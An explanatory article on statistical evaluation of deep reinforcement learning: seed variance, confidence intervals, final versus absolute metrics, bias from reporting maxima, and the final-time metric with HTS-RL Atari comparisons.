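# Measuring deep reinforcement learning: final, fixed-time and time-to-target scores, seed counts and bootstrapped confidence intervals

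## Training runs, policies and scores: what there is to measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Researchers compare algorithms by training each of them on standard tasks and publishing the scores, but comparison is difficult because an algorithm trained twice on the same task usually gets two different scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the results into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

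### One small example

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the beginners' guide to a library of practice tasks, introduces the vocabulary with a task called CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The simulated cart, pole and track are the *environment*. At each *environment step*, the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and chooses a push. It then receives four new numbers and a reward of +1. Under the rules in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, an *episode* ends when the pole leans more than 12°, the cart leaves the track, or 500 steps have passed. The *return* is the total reward from one episode, so in CartPole it equals the number of steps the agent lasted, with a maximum of 500.

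A *policy* is the rule that turns those four numbers into a push. In deep reinforcement learning, the network's weights determine the policy, and training keeps changing them. A *run*, meaning one complete training from a fresh start, therefore produces many policies. Experimenters can save a copy of the policy during the run (a *checkpoint*) and score it in *evaluation episodes*, from which the agent does not learn.

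Suppose somebody trains an agent on CartPole for 100,000 steps, saves a checkpoint every 10,000, and plays ten evaluation episodes with each. In this invented example, the average returns are 22, 48, 110, 190, 260, 410, 500, 230, 480 and 500. Plotted against environment steps, they form the *learning curve* of the run. The drop to 230 at 80,000 steps is not unusual. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw sharp swings between consecutive checkpoints even after they had removed every source of randomness from training.

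### Where the randomness enters

Nagarajan and colleagues list five places where chance gets into a run:

- the initial weights of the network, which the program draws at random;
- exploration, the random actions an agent takes during training to find out what they do;
- the environment itself (CartPole starts every episode from a slightly different position);
- the order of the training data, since many algorithms store past experience and learn from random handfuls of it, called minibatches;
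- the hardware.

The first four use random-number generators. A *seed* is the number that starts such a generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of "random" numbers. Hardware introduces variation in a different way. A graphics processor (GPU) may add up the same numbers in a different order each time, and the order can change the result because computers round. In ordinary double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place.

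To see how much each source of nondeterminism matters, Nagarajan and colleagues built a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. They then reintroduced the sources one at a time on the Atari game Breakout. Each group had five runs of 20 million steps, and each final policy played 100 evaluation episodes.

| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation over five runs | As share of the mean |
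|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Minibatch order | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

The environment row comes from a harder game, in which the previous action repeats with probability 0.25, so its low mean isn't comparable with the others. The ranking of the sources is also uncertain. With five normally distributed runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and the experimenters could not statistically separate the effect of initial weights from that of exploration. The spread for minibatch order is small in the table but rises to 21% of the mean if each run is scored by its best checkpoint instead of its last, because one run once scored above 200.

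In the GPU row, rounding errors in the last digits led to a 12% spread in game scores. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a tiny difference in the weights eventually changes one of the agent's actions. The agent then sees different data, which change the weights further. Supervised learning has no such loop because its dataset is fixed in advance.

How fully a seed determines a run depends on the software and hardware. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover in a simulator they had built to be deterministic. Five runs with one seed gave the identical final return, 18.43, while five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), agents trained on a GPU to allocate an investment portfolio. Repeated runs with a single seed on a single device gave excess returns on test data from −83.1% to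 +306.7%, a range 70% as wide as that across all 100 seeds. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the manual for the neural-network library PyTorch, even identical seeds may give different results on a CPU and a GPU.

Making a run repeatable helps find bugs, but it adds no information about the algorithm. The five identical drone runs, for example, are one result copied five times. "Five seeds" is shorthand for five independent runs.

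### Episodes, policies, runs, tasks

Each evaluation episode belongs to a policy, each policy to a run, each run to a task, and each task to a benchmark. *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2020) compares algorithms on twelve Atari games, scoring ten episodes for each of ten policies in each of five runs per game. That makes 6,000 evaluation episodes per algorithm, but only five runs per game.

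Each layer has its own kind of variation. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure three kinds separately: variation over time within a run, across runs, and across episodes of one fixed policy. These are easy to confuse because they can all appear as a "standard deviation" of the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later training of models, points out that experimenters can work out how many seeds a claim needs only from the spread across independent runs.

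In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) use laboratory rats to explain why claims about an algorithm depend on the number of training runs. They compare an agent to one rat in a maze and an algorithm to a subspecies. Watching the same rat a thousand times gives an excellent description of that rat, but claims about the subspecies require watching more rats.

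### A run's score as one random draw

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) treat the score of a run as one draw of a random variable $X$, whose distribution depends on the algorithm and the task. $N$ runs give a sample $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Researchers usually want to know the true mean $\mu$ of $X$, which they can't observe, so they estimate it with the sample mean $\bar{x}$. When $N$ is small, the sample means can easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order.

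The five drone runs with different seeds will do to illustrate the rest.

The *mean* is their sum divided by five, 18.08. The *standard deviation*, 1.27, measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. More runs make the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate but don't shrink it to zero, because the runs differ.

The *standard error* is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$, here $1.27/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.57$. It estimates how far the sample mean typically lies from $\mu$. It shrinks with more runs, so the same standard deviation over twenty runs would give 0.28.

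A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The common version, based on Student's t-distribution, extends a set number of standard errors to either side of the mean. At 95% confidence that number is 2.776 for five runs, so the interval is 18.08 ± 1.58, or 16.50 to 19.66. (This assumes the published 1.27 is the sample standard deviation, with $N-1$ in the denominator.) Patterson and colleagues give the multiplier as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. It approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows, so having fewer runs tends to widen the interval by increasing both the standard error and the multiplier.

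The 95% refers to the method used to compute the interval. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, with new runs and a new interval each time, a sound method would produce intervals that contain $\mu$ in 95% of the repetitions. The actual percentage is the method's *coverage*, and it can be well below 95%. Patterson and colleagues give an example with DQN, the standard form of deep Q-learning, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of runs there fail badly, so the chance that ten runs include no failure is $0.95^{10}$, or roughly 60%. The sample they show has no failures, and four of the intervals they computed from it were too high to include the true mean. If a "95%" interval missed the mean for every sample without a failure, its coverage would be at most about 40%.

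The mean can mislead when runs fall into separate groups. Patterson and colleagues also trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Most runs ended with a return near −450 and some near −250, so few matched the mean of about −425. The mean is still the usual target, and a sensible one for judging an algorithm's average performance, but somebody who plans to train a single agent may care more about the shape of the distribution.

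Now the layers can go into the arithmetic. Suppose each of $N$ runs delivers one policy, and each policy plays $K$ evaluation episodes. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{NK},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of true quality across runs and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ that of returns within a policy. Say these are 100 and 200 points. Five runs with 100 episodes each give a variance of 2,000 + 80 and a standard error of about 46. Ten times as many episodes bring it down to 45. Ten runs with 50 episodes each, which is the same 500 episodes as at the start, bring it down to 33. And an experimenter who treated the original 500 episodes as 500 independent results would report a standard error of about 10, too small by a factor of more than four.

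The share of score variance that comes from evaluation noise varies. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) estimated it from 60 runs on a small grid-world task by replaying every saved policy three more times with new random numbers. Each final policy had played one episode on each of 64 maps. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between runs' scores for a network with memory, and 37% for a smaller network without it. More episodes would have reduced the spread somewhat, especially for the second network, but most of it came from real differences between trained agents, which only more runs can average out.

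### Reward while learning, or the policy at the end

The choice of score also depends on its purpose, and Henderson and colleagues distinguish two views. In the *online* view, learning is part of the job, so the score measures the reward the agent collects throughout, including in early episodes and during exploratory mistakes. This suits a robot that learns while it works in a warehouse. In the *policy-optimisation* view, training is a way of producing a policy, so the score measures how well that policy does in separate tests. This suits a controller that engineers train in simulation and then install.

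The two can rank algorithms in opposite orders. The CartPole run above finished at 500, and its ten checkpoints average 275. Imagine a rival that scores 60 at the first checkpoint and 350 at the other nine. It averages 321 and finishes at 350. If returns during training roughly followed these curves, the rival wins online and loses on the policy it delivers. (CartPole needs some care here. Every step pays +1, so total reward over a fixed number of steps is the same for every agent, however bad. Patterson and colleagues avoid this by assigning to each step the return of the episode it belongs to, and then averaging over steps.)

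Exploration widens the gap between the views, because the same weights can score differently in training and evaluation episodes. In the Breakout experiments with a deterministic game, the agents still took one action in ten at random late in training, but in evaluation they always took the action they rated highest. Henderson and colleagues concentrate on policy optimisation, and Liu and colleagues' measures also belong to that view because they all use evaluation episodes.

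### Three questions for a protocol

Even within the policy-optimisation view, a learning curve can be reduced to one number in several ways, so an evaluation protocol must first define which policies are scored. In the CartPole run, the last checkpoint scores 500, while the last four average 427.5. The *final metric* averages over the last ten policies of a run, and other protocols use the best policy from any point in the run.

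The final score also depends on when training stops. If the CartPole run had ended at 80,000 steps, its last checkpoint would have scored 230. Training can stop after a set number of environment steps or, as in the *final-time metric* of Liu and colleagues, after a set amount of training time. Their *required-time metric* instead measures how long training takes to reach a given score.

The last part of a protocol is how it reports uncertainty across runs. The sign ± has no fixed meaning, so readers have to check how each paper defines it. Henderson and colleagues use it for standard errors in their tables, while Haridevan and colleagues use it for standard deviations. A paper could report the same five drone runs as 18.08 ± 1.27 using the standard deviation, 18.08 ± 0.57 using the standard error, or 18.08 ± 1.58 using the 95% interval. Liu and colleagues plot the mean of five runs with a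 95% bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the observed runs.

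## The final metric: averaging the last ten policies

The final metric condenses the end of a run into one number: the average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes, ten for each of the last ten policies. If an experimenter evaluates $T$ policies during a run, and $G_{j,k}$ is the return of policy $j$ in its $k$-th evaluation episode, then

$$F = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=T-9}^{T}\;\sum_{k=1}^{10} G_{j,k}.$$

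Suppose the last ten policies of a run have mean scores of 3,100, 2,900, 3,250, 3,050, 2,700, 3,150, 3,200, 2,950, 3,300 and 2,400 points, each over ten episodes. The final metric is the mean of these ten numbers, 3,000. An experimenter who scored only the last policy would report 2,400, and one who picked the best of the ten would report 3,300. Each run produces one value of $F$, and the mean of those values over all runs goes into the results table.

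The formula doesn't specify how many training steps separate the ten policies, and this spacing can change the result. The CartPole run from the previous section had only ten checkpoints, so its final metric would be 275, the mean of the whole learning curve, including the early failures. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) evaluated a policy every 2,000 environment steps, so its last ten policies covered the final 1% of a 2-million-step run or the final 4% of a 500,000-step run.

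### From a table caption to a protocol

Researchers used this measure before it had a name. In September 2017, Henderson and colleagues published two tables comparing network designs, whose captions define each entry as the average return over the last 100 trajectories (episodes) after 2 million training steps. The entry for one design, using the algorithm PPO on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, is 2201 ± 323, based on 500 evaluation episodes across five runs. The 323 is the standard error over the five runs, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 720 points, a third of the mean.

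Five months later, Colas and colleagues introduced the name "final metric", described the ten-by-ten arrangement, and argued against using it. They still reported the metric so that readers could compare their results with earlier work, but they also reported a different measure that they considered "more appropriate and more informative".

In December 2020, Liu, Yeh and Schwing wrote in *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* that both earlier papers "suggest reporting" the final metric. Both groups did report it, but Colas and colleagues argued against it. There is a good statistical argument for the metric.

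### What the averaging removes

The return in any evaluation episode is the sum of three parts: the general level of the run, the amount by which this particular policy lies above or below that level, and the luck of the episode. Let $S$, $P$ and $E$ be the standard deviations of these parts between seeds, policies and episodes. (The variance formula in the previous section assumed one policy per run, so its $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ covered $S$ and $P$ together.) If all the deviations are independent, the final metric of a single run has variance

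$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = S^2 + \frac{P^2}{10} + \frac{E^2}{100}.$$

If $S = 300$, $P = 200$ and $E = 400$, the variance is 90,000 + 4,000 + 1,600 = 95,600, and the standard deviation is about 309. Scoring only the last policy, over ten episodes, gives a variance of 90,000 + 40,000 + 16,000 = 146,000 and a standard deviation of about 382. Most of the improvement comes from using several policies, since playing all 100 episodes with the last policy would only reduce the standard deviation to about 363.

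Averaging does not change the seed variance of 90,000, so the standard deviation cannot fall below 300. With five runs, averaging still reduces the standard error of the mean from 171 to 138. Scoring one policy over ten episodes would require eight runs to do as well, so in this example 90 more evaluation episodes per run avoid the need for three complete training runs.

Real policies are not independent, however, because each one is a slightly altered copy of the one before. Colas and colleagues trained with DDPG, an algorithm for tasks with continuous controls such as motor torques. Between two evaluations it made 1,000 small updates to the network, using a memory of up to a million past steps, of which at most 2,000 were new. A policy that has just become worse will probably still be worse at the next evaluation. If every pair among the ten policies has correlation $\rho$, the policy term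 grows from $P^2/10$ to

$$\frac{P^2}{10}\,(1 + 9\rho).$$

| Correlation between policies | Policy term | Standard deviation of a run's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 309 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 337 |
| 0.9 | 36,400 | 358 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 363 |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten policies reduces the policy noise only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would. At a correlation of 1, all ten are equally good, and the final metric is no more precise than the average score from 100 episodes with the last policy.

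Using a single $\rho$ for every pair is a simplification, since policies further apart in training usually have less in common. Wider spacing would therefore make the averaging more effective, but if the agent is still improving, the earlier policies in the window lower the score. With narrow spacing, a slump that lasts longer than the window lowers the scores of all ten policies at once and is indistinguishable in the results from an unlucky seed.

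### How large the terms are in practice

In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world audit, where the agent has to find and pick up a red ball, the episode term's noise share was 16% for the network with memory and 37% for the smaller network without it, as mentioned earlier. The share was 25% for the difference between the two networks, which were trained in pairs with the same seed.

The audit's replays also allow a direct check on these shares. Evaluation noise should lower the correlation across runs between two replays' scores for the same final policies from 1 to roughly the share of variance that comes from real differences between the policies. The expected correlations are therefore about 0.84 for the network with memory and 0.63 for the other. The measured correlations were 0.81 and 0.70, a reasonable match for 30 runs of each network.

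Unlimited evaluation episodes would have reduced the standard deviation by 8% where they removed 16% of the variance, and by 21% where they removed 37%. The average scores barely changed in the replays (84.0% against 83.9% success, and 58.9% against 58.7%), so one evaluation was noisy but not systematically too high or too low.

Each of these runs contributed one final policy, so the audit can't separate lasting differences between seeds from the momentary state of the policy when training stopped. Separating them requires scoring many policies from the end of the same run, as Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) did in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. They trained five agents, with 50 runs each, on two small simulations, of a medical treatment and of traffic lights. In both, a certain sequence of actions permanently changes how the simulation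 behaves. Every 1,000 steps they tested the current policy on 50 episodes, using the same evaluation seeds each time, which gave 501 scores per run.

Over the last 20 checkpoints, the standard deviation of a single run's score had a median of 5.1 to 21.0 points for DQN, depending on the task and on how many past observations the network received. For TCIRL, the researchers' own method, which stores its value estimates in a table instead of a neural network, it was at most 0.6. For comparison, DQN with four observations finished at an average of 38.1 points in the medical task and 46.1 in traffic. In the medical task, where triggering the change cures the patient, 39 of the 50 runs of this DQN version fell at least once during those 20 checkpoints from triggering it in at least 90% of episodes to triggering it in 20% or fewer.

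The policy term $P$ therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. Averaging the last policies makes almost no difference to TCIRL, but without it a DQN score reflects the moment training happened to stop rather than the run as a whole. Corazza and colleagues smoothed each learning curve with a moving average whose time constant was ten checkpoints, which is similar to the final metric. When they scored each run by its last checkpoint alone, the DQN results varied more across seeds. TCIRL still beat the four-observation DQN in both tasks, but its lead was 18 points in one and 45 in the other, and a smaller lead might have disappeared.

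### Scoring the best policy instead

A DQN run that cures nearly every patient at one checkpoint and few at the next shows the kind of instability that worried Colas and colleagues. They argued that the last policies of an unstable run may be much worse than the best one it found, which a user could have saved. Saving that policy is easy enough, but *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many implementations return the final policy, with no guarantee that it is the best one they encountered.

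Colas and colleagues also objected that an average over several different policies "does not mean much", presumably because a user deploys only one policy. This seems too harsh. The final metric estimates the performance a user should expect after stopping training at an arbitrary moment near the end and keeping the current policy, as many users do.

Their alternative, the *absolute metric*, is the average return over 100 evaluation episodes of the best policy from any point in the run. They computed both measures for 20 runs per algorithm on two tasks, which gave very different results. The section on seed counts explains how they checked the number of runs.

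In Continuous Mountain Car, a weak car earns 100 points for reaching a hilltop and receives a small penalty whenever it accelerates. Until it first reaches the top, it scores best by standing still. Most runs of plain DDPG never found the top, and those that did were unstable afterwards. Colas and colleagues therefore developed GEP-PG, which adds an exploration phase before DDPG. In this phase, the program tries many different behaviours regardless of reward and stores the results in DDPG's memory. On this task, GEP-PG's runs almost always had a good absolute metric because nearly every run found a good policy at some point, but their final metric varied widely because many runs later lost that policy.

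The two measures agreed closely on Half-Cheetah, another version of the two-legged runner, because its learning curves rose until the end and so the best policy came late in the run. The table gives means over 20 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Algorithm | Final metric | Absolute metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, random noise on actions | 3596 (1102) | 3943 (1209) | 10% |
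| DDPG, random noise on network weights | 4961 (1288) | 5445 (1265) | 10% |
| GEP-PG, noise on actions | 4521 (738) | 5033 (833) | 11% |
| GEP-PG, noise on weights | 5740 (573) | 6118 (634) | 7% |
| Exploration phase alone | 2105 (881) | 2140 (881) | 2% |

The ranking is the same in both columns. The exploration phase alone scores almost the same on both metrics because it keeps every policy it has tried, so it can't lose a good one. The standard deviation across runs was higher on the absolute metric for three of the five algorithms and lower for only one. The paper's main result was also no stronger on the absolute metric. With noise on the weights, GEP-PG led DDPG by 780 points on the final metric (95% interval 143 to 1,378) and by 672 on the absolute metric (95% interval 39 to 1,261).

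### Why the highest score is usually too high

A user who can test policies and keep the best one has good reason to prefer the absolute metric. But it is a problem when researchers report the highest point of the learning curve without testing that policy again.

Suppose a run produces 1,000 equally good policies, each with a true average return of 3,000, and that the standard deviation between episodes is 400 as before. An average over ten episodes then has a standard deviation of $400/\sqrt{10} \approx 126$. Some of the 1,000 averages will be too high by luck, and the highest will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the true value. The experimenter would therefore report about 3,410 instead of 3,000. With only 20 policies, the reported score would still be about 3,236.

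Fresh evaluation episodes remove this error, because the luck that made a policy win doesn't carry over to them. Over 100 new episodes, the winner would score about 3,000, give or take 40. The absolute metric avoids most of the error, because policies play only ten episodes each during training, so at least 90 of the 100 episodes in the score must be new. Even if the ten winning episodes stay in the average, the error shrinks to about 41 points.

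*What Broke & Why* describes the same problem in training a language model with reinforcement learning. Checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on 36 questions, where chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 16 percentage points in either direction. The best checkpoints scored 7 to 11 points lower when retested on 500 samples. The version ranked first in its family stayed first, but the margins between neighbouring checkpoints had been smaller than the noise.

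Re-testing the winner gives an unbiased score for that policy, but another policy may still be better. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of learning on a physical cart and pole, recommends evaluating every policy briefly during training, then evaluating the best candidates for much longer. The policy that scored highest in the short evaluations was not necessarily the best in the longer ones.

A stricter method chooses a checkpoint on one set of tasks and scores it on another. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and then scores it on the separate benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. It applies this rule to its own method and to every competitor, so a competitor that deteriorated late in training could still be scored on an earlier checkpoint. The reported standard deviation comes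 from three repeated evaluations of one trained checkpoint, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. Reveron-Fonseca did something similar in a second part of the grid-world audit, choosing policies on 32 maps and scoring them on 64 others that no agent had seen.

Even careful testing of the best policy doesn't measure how long the agent stayed that good. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, the method DEAS was trained to close a dishwasher, and its runs peaked at an average success rate of 97.0% but ended at 27.2%. A steady method with the same peak would get the same score on the absolute metric.

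Across the benchmark's nine main tasks, the best checkpoint beat the mean of the last five by an average of 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the method, with DEAS showing the largest gap. These gaps reflect both real decline and luck. With 100 episodes per checkpoint and about 20 checkpoints, luck alone could add about 9 points if every checkpoint had a true success rate of 50%. It would probably add less here because all checkpoints were evaluated on the same 100 seeds, so some of the luck was common to all of them. The benchmark's main table uses the mean of the last five checkpoints because that choice is fixed in advance.

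The absolute metric also needs far more evaluation than the final metric. On Half-Cheetah, Colas and colleagues ran ten evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps after every 2,000 steps of training. A whole run therefore had 2 million training steps and 10 million evaluation steps, but the horizontal axis of the learning curve counts only the training steps. The final metric needs just the last ten evaluations, or 100,000 steps. The difference hardly matters in a fast simulator, but on a real robot the search for the best policy could take longer than the training.

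Some researchers have taken the maximum over runs instead of policies. Henderson and colleagues complained in 2017 that papers often reported only the top few of several runs. With a standard deviation of 309 between runs, the best of five is on average about 360 points above the mean. Evaluating the best run on fresh episodes doesn't remove this gap, because its policies really are better than those of an ordinary run, which is what the next user of the algorithm should expect.

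### CURL, SUNRISE and a borrowed baseline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, August 2021) showed how much a comparison can be distorted when only one side reports a maximum. It examined Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which the agent gets only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Two algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, had appeared to improve on an older one, DER. But the published scores for CURL and SUNRISE came from protocols that involved a maximum, whereas those for DER measured performance at the end of training.

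Agarwal and colleagues retrained DER and CURL with 100 runs per game and scored each run on 100 evaluation episodes after training. Under this shared protocol, the evidence strongly favoured DER over CURL. When they then scored DER by CURL's protocol, its results were far above those CURL's developers had reported for CURL. Changing the protocol had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. The difference in protocol also accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead over DER.

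Having every paper report the maximum would remove the mismatch, but it would still favor erratic algorithms over steady ones. Suppose two algorithms both average 3,000 points, one with $P = 200$ and the other with $P = 50$, and their policies vary independently. If each algorithm's result is the best score among 20 policies, each scored over ten episodes, the erratic one will get about 3,440 and the steady one about 3,250. Some of that lead is real for a user who can identify and save the best policy, but a user who keeps the policy from the end of training gets 3,000 on average from either algorithm.

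Agarwal and colleagues call it "relatively safe" to average the scores from the final training episodes. The final metric applies the same idea to evaluation episodes and has the same main advantage, which is that nobody looks at the scores before deciding which policies count.

### Averaging the whole learning curve

The *area under the learning curve* counts every evaluated policy, not just the last ten. Reveron-Fonseca, for example, evaluated each run 21 times, joined the scores with straight lines, and divided the area beneath them by the length of training. The result is the average score over training, so an agent can raise it by learning earlier or by reaching a higher final score. Because it uses only evaluation episodes, it leaves out the mistakes an agent makes while exploring.

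The area under the curve tends to vary less between runs than final success does, because it averages so many evaluations. By Reveron-Fonseca's estimate, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the two grid-world networks would take 9 pairs of runs with the area under the curve and 43 with final success. But the measured difference between the networks was also smaller in area. Both did badly in the first half of training, so they differed by only 5.8 points in area, against 25.1 points in final success. By the same formula, detecting these differences would take about seven pairs of runs with the area under the curve and two with final success, so final success needed fewer runs in this comparison even though it is noisier.

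The two measures can also rank agents differently. In the second part of the audit, Reveron-Fonseca compared the network with memory to an equally large one without memory that received the current time step as an extra input. The network with memory finished 4.9 points ahead on the test maps, but its area under the curve was 2.8 points lower because the other network had learned faster early on. Corazza and colleagues give an example in which only speed differed. Whenever TCIRL revises its model of the task, it carries over what it has already learned. Without this feature, its average score over the first 100,000 steps of the medical task was 15.5 points lower, but after 500,000 steps the two versions were within 0.2 points of each other, so the final metric would have missed the benefit.

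Reducing the learning curve to a yes or no worked much worse. Reveron-Fonseca's protocol counted the task as "acquired" once two consecutive evaluations reached at least 75% success. Of the 30 runs with memory, 26 met this criterion. When the same saved policies were evaluated again with new random numbers, the result changed for 8 of the 30. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the result, because a little noise can move a run close to the threshold across it.

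The choice between these measures comes down to what a user will do with the training run:

| Measure | Policies it includes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final metric | The last ten | How good is a typical policy near the end of training? |
| Absolute metric | The best one, over 100 episodes | How good a policy can a user get by testing policies throughout and saving the best? |
| Highest point of the learning curve | The best one, not tested again | No clear question, since the score mixes quality with luck |
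| Area under the learning curve | All of them | How well does the agent perform on average over the whole of training? |

Where the evaluation budget allows it, reporting the final and absolute metrics together, as Colas and colleagues did, is more informative than reporting either alone. On Half-Cheetah the two are within about 11% of each other, so a user can safely use the policy from the end of training. When the gap is large, as on the dishwasher task, where success fell by 70 points after its peak, a user has reason to save checkpoints and test them before choosing one.

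## The final-time metric: performance under a fixed training time

Most papers stop every algorithm after the same number of environment steps. The final-time metric instead stops them after the same amount of training time, which can change their ranking.

Suppose algorithm A gains 1 point per 1,000 steps and runs at 1,000 steps a second, while B gains 2 points per 1,000 steps but runs at only 400 steps a second. After a million steps, B leads by 2,000 points to 1,000. After 1,000 seconds, A has taken a million steps and B only 400,000, so A leads by 1,000 to 800. The speed of learning is the product of two factors:

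$$\frac{\text{points}}{\text{second}} = \frac{\text{points}}{\text{step}} \times \frac{\text{steps}}{\text{second}}.$$

The first factor is *sample efficiency* and the second is *throughput*. A comparison at equal steps ignores throughput.

Real gaps in throughput can be far larger than in this example. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes training an underwater robot to follow pipelines. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, completed 20 million steps in 7.3 minutes. DDPG, SAC and TD3, which store past data and learn from them repeatedly, completed between 1.8 and 9 million steps in 29 to 82 minutes.

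In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) checked whether algorithms rank differently by training time than by steps. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps, but PPO often reached a good score sooner. The order reversed on finger-spin, for example, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning. However, PPO collected data from 2,048 copies of the environment at once, while the others used one copy each. These are the usual settings, so the result is useful to anyone who plans to use them, but it doesn't show that PPO is inherently faster. The graphs also present the runs differently, with those against time highlighting the best of six and those against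 steps showing the mean.

### The system behind the measure

Liu, Yeh and Schwing introduced the final-time metric in *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* because they had built a faster way to run existing algorithms, and comparing scores after a fixed number of steps would not have shown the speedup. Their system, HTS-RL, is a compromise between synchronous and asynchronous designs. Synchronous programs, such as the versions of A2C and PPO in their comparison, advance all copies of the environment together, wait for the slowest, and stop collecting data while the network learns. In IMPALA, which is asynchronous, the actors keep collecting data and put it in a queue for the learner. This raises throughput, but the policy that produced the data may be tens or hundreds of updates old by the time the learner uses the data. Learning from the data of such a *stale policy* is less stable and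 takes more data. HTS-RL has two data stores. The actors fill one while the learner works through the other, and the stores swap roles only when both sides have finished. The data are therefore exactly one update old, and the copies of the environment wait for each other only once every several steps.

Liu and colleagues estimate the average lag of an asynchronous system as

$$\frac{n\rho}{1-n\rho},$$

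where $n$ is the number of actors and $\rho$ is the rate at which one actor produces data, divided by the rate at which the learner can use them. In their example from a football simulator, an actor produces 100 frames a second and the learner handles 4,000, so $\rho = 1/40$. The lag is 0.67 with 16 actors, 9 with 36 and 39 with 39. Adding actors costs little until the learner is nearly saturated, and then the data go stale very quickly. (The experiments below used 16 actors. If the rates on Atari were similar, stale policies would explain little of IMPALA's poor results.)

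### Twelve Atari games against the clock

The final-time metric is the final metric computed when training reaches a fixed time limit, so it averages the scores of the last ten policies evaluated before the limit.

On Atari, Liu and colleagues applied HTS-RL to A2C and compared it with ordinary A2C and IMPALA. Each of the five runs per game used 16 parallel environments on a single machine. The time limit was how long IMPALA, the fastest method, took to finish 20 million steps.

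| Game | IMPALA | A2C | HTS-RL (A2C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 339 ± 10 | 775 ± 166 | **942 ± 100** |
| Beam Rider | 4000 ± 690 | 4392 ± 134 | **6995 ± 420** |
| Breakout | 201 ± 133 | 362 ± 29 | **413 ± 37** |
| Frostbite | 73 ± 2 | 272 ± 14 | **315 ± 12** |
| James Bond | 82 ± 10 | 438 ± 59 | **474 ± 88** |
| Krull | 2546 ± 551 | 7560 ± 892 | **7737 ± 609** |
| KungFu Master | 9516 ± 3311 | **30752 ± 6641** | 30020 ± 3559 |
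| Ms. Pac-Man | 807 ± 170 | 1236 ± 292 | **1675 ± 459** |
| Q*bert | 4116 ± 610 | 12479 ± 1965 | **13682 ± 1873** |
| Seaquest | 458 ± 2 | **1833 ± 6** | 1831 ± 7 |
| Space Invaders | **1142 ± 207** | 596 ± 69 | 731 ± 80 |
| Star Gunner | 8560 ± 918 | 41414 ± 3826 | **52666 ± 5182** |

HTS-RL has the highest mean in nine of the twelve games. A2C leads slightly in KungFu Master and by two points in Seaquest, and IMPALA wins Space Invaders easily. Liu and colleagues write that HTS-RL achieves "significantly higher rewards" than both rivals, and in the appendix that it "consistently" beats them in the same amount of time. Those three games contradict the second claim. For the first, they report no significance test and don't define the ± in the table. If it is a standard deviation over five runs, the leads over A2C in Krull, James Bond and Q*bert are smaller than one standard error of the difference.

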